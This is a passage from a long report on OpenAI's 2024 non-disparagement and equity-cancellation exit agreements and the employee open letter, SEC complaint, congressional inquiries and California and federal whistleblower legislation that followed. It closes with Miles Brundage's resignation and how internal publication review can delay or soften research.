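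Statutes gave departing employees only narrow protection. Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code protects workers who disclose conduct that they have reason to believe is unlawful. Workplace harassment would clearly qualify, but a complaint that OpenAI was moving too fast towards AGI would not, unless the speaker had reason to believe that the company was breaking the law. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for labour rights, ruled against separation agreements that, like OpenAI's, contain non-disparagement clauses and forbid people to discuss the terms. But the ruling protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions, and Kokotajlo mostly wanted to discuss the danger to the public.

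Under OpenAI's release, employees kept the rights under federal labour law that they cannot sign away. They could also file a complaint with a government agency or give it information, but they gave up any money they might receive as a result. That term mattered again when whistleblowers complained to the federal securities regulator that summer. If a court struck out one clause, the others would remain in force.

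Some of the wording was also unclear. The promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships might cover any act that made the company less attractive to investors, including support for stricter regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, read it more narrowly, as a ban on taking away the company's business relationships. Another former employee had assumed on signing that the non-disparagement clause couldn't apply to true and reasonable criticism.

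Most departing employees could not afford to test the threat. The release sent disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a judge and jury, and the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees. OpenAI also controlled the units and the sales, so even an employee who believed the threat was empty would have had to challenge the company to get her money. The clause could therefore keep people quiet even if it would probably have failed in arbitration.

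### From the first report to the apology

OpenAI did not answer Piper before the first article appeared on Friday 17 May. Afterwards, a spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a release or a non-disparagement agreement. People close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

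The next day, Altman repeated on X that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said his team had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee who had signed one of the old agreements could contact him to have it fixed. A commenter on simeon_c's thread noticed that this offer left out Kokotajlo, who had not signed.

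Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, took some of the blame in a message to staff that reached the press. He wrote that the provision had existed since 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me".

On 22 May, Vox published a second article that included many of the documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman's signature appeared three times in the holding company's incorporation documents, which were dated 10 April 2023 and contained the powers to cancel equity and block its sale.

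Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening, OpenAI told Vox in a fuller statement that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

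### Altman's statement against the documents

Altman's claim that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity may well be true. The leaked documents show no cancellations, and no former employee reported one in May 2024. But the threat could work without any cancellations, because if almost everyone signed for fear of losing their equity, OpenAI would have little occasion to take it.

Kokotajlo was the obvious test case, but on 18 May it was too early to tell what OpenAI would do about his units. The company's own documents called for it to act when the 60 days in its letter ran out. He left in April, so that could not have happened before the end of May.

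Altman's promise about the future, that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", was harder to reconcile with the exit documents. The standard letter let departing employees keep their vested units only if they signed, and the release listed those same units as the payment for signing. His statement was a welcome change of policy, but he did not describe it as one. It also did not mention tender offers, so OpenAI could keep the promise in full and still prevent a critic from selling.

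Altman's claim that he "did not know" is the most disputed part. He signed documents containing the terms in April 2023, but he may not have read them, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. But the terms granted unusual powers over the pay of nearly everyone who worked for him, and Vox counted several passages that did so. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge.

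The provision had been in place since 2019 and had stayed out of the press for about five years, largely because the release required everyone who signed it to keep it secret. Some people defended Altman by arguing that he is too shrewd to have approved terms that were bound to cause a scandal when they came out, but that defence holds only if the terms were likely to come out.

Kwon's position was different because he had signed the letter itself when he was general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. He admitted that the error had gone on too long, but he presented it as something the team had "caught" a month before his message, which would be late April. Lightcap signed a release on the old terms as late as 29 April, and staff were pressing leavers to meet the seven-day deadline that same spring, so OpenAI was still sending out the contract even if it had already noticed the problem.

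Money is probably a better explanation for why so many departing staff signed the agreements than for why so few spoke out afterwards. One former employee who had moved to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed the release without realising that OpenAI could take back equity or block its sale. This person had felt some pressure to keep to the agreement, mainly because they wanted AI companies to trust them with confidential information. They thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to hold people back, as did the fear that a company would stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for their friends inside.

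### The release of former staff

In a memo to former employees on 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", according to CNBC, which saw the memo. The company also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. Non-solicitation clauses restrict former staff from recruiting old colleagues. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees, since it did not extend to mutual non-disparagement agreements.

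In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI had some reason to treat these agreements separately, because both sides had negotiated and received something. But usually only senior people can bargain for such a promise, so the exception probably kept the clause in force for some of those who knew the most. The journalist who broke the story believed that Sutskever had a mutual agreement, and that the Anthropic leaders who came from OpenAI probably did too.

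Some former employees confirmed their release at once. BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees* reported that Andrew Carr posted the message he had received and commented "I guess that settles that". Another, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to do the same, but the email released him only from his promises not to disparage the company or recruit its staff. He was still obliged not to reveal that there had been a non-disparagement agreement, so he could not announce that it was over. He wrote back to the human resources department and got permission before speaking publicly. He wondered whether others were staying quiet for the same reason.

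The wording differed for people who had left after 2019, when staff began to receive equity. Their emails said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which seems to cover the secrecy clause as well, but OpenAI could change its mind. The former employee who had gone to METR also pointed out that the release could be modified only in a document signed by both parties, and an email from OpenAI alone may not meet that requirement. The practical risk was small, because OpenAI would have had a weak case and bad publicity if it had sued after sending such an email.

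Critics compiled a list of more than 500 former employees who might have signed the exit agreements. Around the beginning of June, they could find only five who had publicly said they had been released. At least a dozen people on the list were working on AI policy, and the critics worried that some officials and advisers might be unable to speak frankly about a company they were supposed to assess. Hilton, who had himself signed and been released, doubted that the clause had constrained them much, because people in such posts usually avoid criticising individual companies anyway. The critics replied that this was a good reason to disclose the agreements, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether someone was being tactful or was bound by an agreement.

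The journalist behind the Vox articles was confident that OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen of her sources and many other former employees had told her so, and nobody had contacted her to say they were left out. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but those who asked for a release received one. Her evidence is considerably better than the count of five, because most people who get a legal email from a former employer do not post about it.

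Two of the policy researchers who left that spring, Gretchen Krueger and Cullen O'Keefe, were never bound by the clause because they either had not signed the release or had not received one. The clause therefore does not explain the lack of detail in Krueger's thread, although she still had an ordinary duty of confidentiality.

### Kokotajlo's units and the new sale rules

Kokotajlo very probably kept his equity. In its memo of 23 May, OpenAI said it had not cancelled vested units and would not cancel them, whether or not the holder had signed, and he was the best-known person who hadn't. His statements about what he "gave up" predate the memo. They describe what he believed he was losing when he decided not to sign, so they are the right basis for judging his sincerity. There is no public record of whether he has since sold any of the units.

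The memo did not settle how he or anyone else could sell their equity. Before it went out, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". This carefully worded answer addressed price, which had not been the complaint. Former staff could sell less than current staff and had to wait longer, and Fortune (2024) reported that earlier offers had also penalised those who joined competitors.

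OpenAI changed these rules in June 2024. In a document shared through its equity software, the company told holders that "all sellers (current and former service providers) will have the same sales limit", according to CNBC. The new policy removed the gap between the $2 million and $10 million limits, and much of the financial penalty for having left. But the policy did not give former staff a contractual right to sell, and discretion in the incorporation documents had allowed the earlier unequal treatment.

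Later sales suggest that OpenAI kept to the change for at least the next year. Fortune noted that the December 2024 tender offer might allow Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who were all at Anthropic by then, to sell any OpenAI equity they still owned. In August 2025, current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of stock to investors including SoftBank at a valuation of $500 billion (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*).

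The employee sale of February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Units worth $2 million then would have been worth about $11.6 million at the 2025 price if they had risen in line with the company's value and new investors had not diluted them. Someone who refused to sign in April 2024, expecting to lose all their vested equity, was therefore risking several times its paper value at the time.

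## The open letter, the complaints and the whistleblower laws that followed

By June 2024 OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism, but some of them wanted more. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter asking companies to let staff warn outsiders about serious risks even when nobody had broken a law. Similar demands soon reached the federal securities regulator, Congress and the California legislature.

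### The four principles

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two other former employees and all four current employees signed anonymously. The remaining signatories, Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there, both gave their names. Only the current OpenAI employees all stayed anonymous, which fits the complaint that OpenAI staff feared retaliation, but five current employees across the two companies are far too few to prove it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent scientists in the field, endorsed the letter.

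The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and dangers that outsiders don't, but have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. The companies also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this. OpenAI's nonprofit board is an obvious example. Until governments supervised the companies effectively, employees would be among the few people who could hold them to account.

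Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, such as a company falsifying its accounts. In 2024 it was probably legal for a company to release a new model after one week of testing for dangerous abilities, even if an employee thought it needed ten. The company might therefore have been free to dismiss her for telling a newspaper about the plan.

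The signatories therefore asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity and similar benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
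3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of what the signatories wanted on criticism and equity. Letting employees publish confidential information was much harder for any company to accept, because an AI developer has legitimate secrets, including weaknesses in its security, and a single employee could misjudge what is safe to reveal. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then. They did not define "adequate" or say who would decide whether a process qualified.

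### Platformer's criticism

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published the same day, found little substance in the charges. The technology newsletter pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times concerned Microsoft's tests of Bing, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters do not connect their general fears to their companies' products and policies, and say little about what safe development would look like in practice. It preferred a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the dismissed Superalignment researcher, had published that day.

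Platformer acknowledged that the details might be missing because the signatories were still bound by confidentiality agreements. After OpenAI's promises in May, they were free to criticise the company but not to publish confidential evidence.

Confidentiality agreements are a good reason for the letter's lack of evidence, but a poor one for its failure to describe safe development. No such agreement prevented the signatories from setting out what a careful company would do, and OpenAI's own policy researchers had published proposals on testing and licensing while they worked there. But the signatories wanted to establish a right to speak, and technical recommendations would have been a different project.

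Platformer saw the episode as part of a pattern in which technology companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and break up the team after its members speak out. One of its examples was Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. Haugen had copied internal documents and given them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, so she could support her claims in a way that the thirteen signatories could not.

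### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also filed a formal complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler on 1 July, and the Washington Post first reported the story on 13 July. Whistleblowers gave a copy of the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and his office shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

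The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An employer can therefore break the rule through the wording of a contract, even if it has never sued anybody.

Kohn's law firm published a summary of the allegations, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). According to the firm, OpenAI had

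- used non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC
- required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- made staff keep secret the very agreements that contained the violations
- made staff give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The allegation about payments matches the exit release that Vox published. The SEC can pay a whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. If it collected $10 million, an employee who honoured OpenAI's terms would lose between $1 million and $3 million.

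The release supports the allegation about consent less well, because it allowed people to give information to government agencies. The complainants had also given the SEC other contracts, including ones that staff signed to get their jobs, and may have found the consent requirement there. The complaint is confidential, so outsiders have only the complainants' side of the argument and no easy way to check it.

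OpenAI had already promised to change its exit papers, but that did not necessarily protect it from a penalty. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR, even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact the employees who had signed. Kohn cited this case in his letter. He asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell all current and former staff about the violations and their right to report.

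OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and no SEC order against OpenAI over these agreements appears to have become public since. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have met only part of what the open letter's signatories wanted, because the rule protects reports about securities law. Someone who thought OpenAI was misleading its investors about safety could have used it, but not someone who simply thought the company was moving too fast.

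### Questions from Congress

On 22 July, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Sam Altman a letter with twelve questions about safety, security and employment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would remove any other terms that could penalise critics, such as its power to keep them out of tender offers. They also noted that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers requires them to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practice.

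Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreement was mutual, according to NDTV (2024). The company had made the same exception in May.

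Kwon was less direct about tender offers. The senators had asked about OpenAI's power to block sales, but he repeated its assurance that it would not cancel vested equity. The equal sales limits OpenAI had introduced in June would have been a better answer.

The senators also asked whether OpenAI would keep its July 2023 promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, and cited a Fortune report that it had never done so. Kwon said the company would keep the promise over several years, and Altman repeated the commitment on X the next day. But Kwon said the promise covered only a share of the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that it applied to safety research in general. Many people had understood it as a commitment to the Superalignment team, which no longer existed.

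The wording matters a lot at a fast-growing company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had promised safety research 20 units in total. If it had 500 units two years later, those 20 units would be only 4 per cent of its capacity. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise while safety research shrank as a share of its work, the trend that worried Kokotajlo.

Grassley (2024) sent his own letter on 1 August, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records. He cited both the SEC complaint and the open letter of 4 June. He asked for copies of the corrected agreements, the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced. He also combined the complaint about exit contracts with a wider one about safety, citing a Washington Post report that OpenAI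 had rushed the testing of its new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date.

A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked Altman about protections for whistleblowers and against conflicts of interest. They wanted to know "whether federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). One of their examples was the testing of GPT-4 in India, which Kokotajlo had first made public two months earlier. The story was specific enough for them to raise with the company, although Platformer had treated it as a sign of how little the signatories had to offer.

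### The letter on SB 1047

The former employees argued for SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers to publish a safety and security protocol, and would have protected employees who told the state's Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to its author, state senator Scott Wiener. Kwon, who signed the letter, supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. He wrote that risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He argued that every agency would be weaker if states competed for the same few specialists. He also warned that the bill could slow innovation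 and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon listed three federal AI bills that OpenAI supported. He did not mention the state bill's protection for whistleblowers.

Kokotajlo and Saunders answered the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They were disappointed by its opposition to the bill but not surprised. They called its complaints unconstructive and doubted its good faith, for several reasons:

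- The federal measures that OpenAI cited would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
- OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements as voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping those commitments.
- OpenAI had issued a similar warning about leaving over the European Union's AI Act, and developers had not left. The California bill would also apply to any company doing business in the state, so moving away would not help.
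- Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, including before Congress, and now opposed some.

They compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance.

Their argument about the voluntary commitments is the hardest for OpenAI to answer. If the company intended to keep its promises, a duty to demonstrate this should have been a small burden. Their point about relocation is weaker, because Kwon had quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's fear that companies might decide not to release models in California, and a law that applies to everyone doing business there makes that more likely. A preference for federal law doesn't show bad faith, since many businesses sincerely dislike following different rules in each state.

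In June, Kokotajlo had presented the Bing allegation as something he had been told. He and Saunders now stated it more firmly, writing that the deployment in India was "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". As support, they cited the New York Times article that contained his earlier claim.

The open letter called for freedom to take concerns to the public. Eleven weeks later, Saunders and Kokotajlo accepted a narrower right in SB 1047, which protected only disclosures to government officials. They praised this as a careful way of balancing safety against companies' intellectual property.

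Their letter was addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom, Senate leader Mike McGuire and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. A second copy, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), is dated 23 August and has the same three addressees. News reports differ on who received it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* and Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* named Newsom, while Goldman wrote that it was sent to Wiener. Goldman may have confused this letter with one from OpenAI, which did go to Wiener.

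The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He did not adopt OpenAI's main argument, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said he was disappointed and warned that catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly.

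### Kokotajlo's count of the safety staff

Four days after the date on the SB 1047 letter, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. By his figures, about 14 had left, or 47 per cent, so Goldman's "nearly half" and The Decoder's "about half" are both accurate. Some people later repeated the claim as "more than half", which would require at least 16 departures.

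The estimate comes from one former employee who had left in April, so he must have depended partly on what friends at the company told him. He did not define who counted as working on AGI safety, and it is unclear how he counted new recruits or former Superalignment staff who had moved to other teams. OpenAI did not give Goldman its own figure.

Some of the departures are easy to confirm. Goldman named ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and John Schulman, another co-founder. If Kokotajlo included all ten, they make up most of his fourteen. But they were technical researchers, so his estimate is little help in working out how many people had left the policy teams. He also made it before Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell resigned that autumn.

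### OpenAI's hotline and California's SB 53

OpenAI responded to the demands of June 2024 partly by pointing to its anonymous hotline and later publishing its internal policy on raising concerns. These measures partly provide the anonymous process the open letter called for, but the signatories had also wanted a route to regulators and an independent organisation, and anonymity that employees could verify. A company can also change its own policy at any time.

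In 2025, California replaced part of this discretion with a legal duty. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Under the law, developers of the most powerful models may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or punish them for reporting one. These employees can report to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who reports through it informed about the company's response.

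SB 53 addresses one problem that the open letter's signatories described, because the danger being reported does not have to be illegal. But it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The protection is also meant for staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. A policy researcher with Gretchen Krueger's worries about inequality and documentation would probably not qualify on either count.

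According to the California State Senate, Wiener made the case for SB 53 by naming OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic as companies whose voluntary safety commitments the bill would write into law. He also pointed to the industry's own reports of worrying jumps in capability. This argument is close to the one Kokotajlo and Saunders had made about SB 1047, but it does not rest on the exit agreements.

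### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with Schatz among its five original co-sponsors (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Each senator had written to Altman about OpenAI's agreements the previous summer. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, Grassley blamed AI companies' "restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements" for discouraging disclosures to the government. He described an industry-wide problem, but his 2024 letter leaves little doubt that the OpenAI case helped put it on his agenda.

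The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, or security failures that could let someone steal AI technology. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

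| Measure | What a person can report | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open letter's principles | Any risk-related concern | The board, regulators, an independent body or the public | A request to companies |
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | In force |
| SB 1047 | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | California's Attorney General | Vetoed in 2024 |
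| SB 53 | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | The Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people in the company | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Security failures, breaches of federal law or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | Pending |

None of these laws or bills would have fully covered what Kokotajlo did in 2024. They protect reports made to officials or within the company, but he spoke to newspapers. His main worry, that OpenAI would not be ready for AGI, is also hard to present as a specific danger. The federal bill would have been more useful if he had taken the story about Bing to the Justice Department.

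Supporters of a stronger law still rely on his case. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, begin with his choice between his equity and his freedom to speak. They argue that the law offered little protection and that media coverage made OpenAI back down. They also cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that outsiders can almost never prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

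The federal bill has attracted support from both parties but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of the bill to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it. As of June 2026, Legisletter had recorded no action on the bill since its referral to that committee. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can stop by objecting. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500.

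A separate proposal in the House could weaken the California law before Congress passes a federal one. In June 2026, Trahan, who had questioned Altman in August 2024, published a draft AI package with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also supports the whistleblower bill. For three years, it would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would come under federal control. Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the final text also displaced SB 53's whistleblower section, AI employees in California would need Grassley's bill, or something like it, to replace that protection.

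## Miles Brundage's resignation and the limits on publishing from inside

On 23 October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. One of his reasons was that he could not publish on every subject he cared about. The whistleblower laws and bills that followed the open letter would not have helped him, because they protect people who report a danger, and a policy researcher mostly wants to publish arguments. An employer can normally decide what its staff publish as part of their job.

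### Brundage's three reasons

Brundage explained his decision in a long post on his newsletter, answering questions he expected people to ask. He called advising OpenAI's executives and board on AGI readiness "essentially my dream job", but had concluded that he could do more from outside the industry.

The first reason Brundage gave for leaving was opportunity cost. He had no time at OpenAI for some research he considered important, and he thought parts of it would have more effect if he did it elsewhere. He included publishing in this, saying it was hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its output "from so many different angles".

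Brundage had not always agreed with OpenAI's stance on publication review, but he thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy. But he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much."

His second reason was that he wanted to be less biased. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and he was sure some bias had entered his analysis despite his efforts. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial interest in them. If an OpenAI employee recommends licensing AI developers, for example, a reader has to consider whether OpenAI would gain from it, however good the argument is.

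Finally, Brundage had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do to prepare for more powerful AI, and where the gaps were. The rest of the world also had to prepare, partly by regulating OpenAI and its competitors, and he believed he could help more with that from outside.

Brundage declined to rank these reasons. He wrote that they were related and that each had played some part, so it would be wrong to say publication review alone drove him out. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage put it more cautiously, complaining about the range of topics he could publish on but not accusing OpenAI of changing his conclusions. The constraints may have "become too much"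 because the company tightened its rules, or because he had more to say than before.

### Other explanations for his departure

Meyer suggested that Brundage might have resigned because parts of his job had gone to senior hires, a motive Brundage did not mention. This often happens to early employees of fast-growing technology companies, and people in Silicon Valley call it "getting layered". OpenAI had hired Anna Makanju, a former national security official, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, and by Meyer's account they had taken over some of Brundage's work on near-term policy. In October, Brundage's economists moved to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, which Meyer thought might have finally led Brundage to resign. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment.

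This explanation is plausible and fits Brundage's complaint that he could not work on everything he thought important. Meyer also believed that Brundage's job had shrunk to preparing for a superhuman AGI, but Brundage understood the job more broadly. He used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, including systems well short of superhuman.

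Obsolete read Brundage's third reason as a possible sign of frustration. It quoted a commentator on X who doubted that Brundage had run out of things to tell OpenAI's executives, and concluded that they must not have been listening. That is possible, but an adviser can also decide that he has made his case and leave the decision to others.

Brundage may also have had a reason to be mild. As Obsolete pointed out, harsh criticism from a departing researcher puts pressure on a company but also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. If the company's culture can still improve, deterring them could make matters worse. Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, were among the many people who commented on drafts of the post. The post is therefore probably milder than it could have been, which makes Brundage's remark about the constraints more telling.

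### Not ready, and whether OpenAI was on track

Brundage said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial.

Brundage also wrote that being ready is a different question from being on track to be ready "at the relevant time". Meyer quoted the first part of his answer but left out this distinction, and the answer reads more like an accusation without it.

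Brundage thought that whether OpenAI was on track depended on how its safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed the incentives of AI companies, and how difficult safety turned out to be. He regarded recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

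Brundage thought people considering a job at OpenAI should take one "in many/most cases". He thought it especially valuable to work there on safety, security and spreading the benefits of AI, or to build products and use one's influence to make them safer. He argued that people inside AI companies had unusual power over important decisions because regulation settled few of them.

In his farewell message to staff, which Obsolete reprinted, Brundage wrote that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. He said staff had an obligation to speak their minds, especially when it was hard, and warned that OpenAI would not make the right decisions if it gave in to groupthink. He also wrote that he was leaving partly to be able to "publish freely". He evidently felt freer to disagree with colleagues inside the company than to take his research to the public.

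### How publication review can change a paper

OpenAI's publication review is its internal process for approving, changing or stopping research that staff want to publish. Brundage's post shows that OpenAI had a written policy, that it revised this policy several times, and that people checked work from several angles. He did not name the reviewers or say in what order they read a paper. Daniel Kokotajlo said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on the outcome. OpenAI does not appear to have published the policy itself.

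To see why a company might object to a paper, suppose a policy researcher argues that AI companies should give outside testers at least a month with every new model, and uses her employer's next model as a case study.

| Ground | A reviewer's objection | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | She describes how testers got past the model's safeguards | Remove the method and keep the result |
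| Legal | She writes that the company broke a promise to a regulator | Have a lawyer check the facts and wording |
| Commercial | She reveals the model's abilities and launch date | Publish after the launch |
| Reputational | She concludes that a competitor tests more carefully | Change or remove the conclusion |

Her argument can survive the first three objections if she removes some details or publishes later, but a reviewer who raises a reputational objection dislikes the conclusion itself. The grounds are also hard to separate, because a manager who finds a paper embarrassing can call it a legal risk. Sometimes it is one, since a regulator or an opponent in court could quote it.

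Internal review can delay a paper even if no one rejects it. If five reviewers read it in turn and each takes a week, the review takes five weeks, or ten if they all have to reread it after a round of changes. By the time the paper comes out, the model it discusses may no longer be current. Brundage seems to have had such delays in mind when he predicted that the speed with which he shared his findings would be "quite different from what's possible in industry".

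Reviewers can also soften a paper. They might change a recommendation that governments "should require" a month of testing to say that governments should "consider encouraging" it. They can narrow the paper by removing the case study, which leaves a general argument with no evidence from the company that knows most about the subject. After several rounds, the author may drop the paper and work on something easier, and colleagues who saw this may never start a similar paper.

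Brundage's remarks suggest delays and abandoned topics at OpenAI, Kokotajlo described researchers holding back, and unnamed sources later said that the company had scaled back some economic studies. No draft showing OpenAI's reviewers softening an author's wording appears to have become public.

### Altman's objection to Helen Toner's paper

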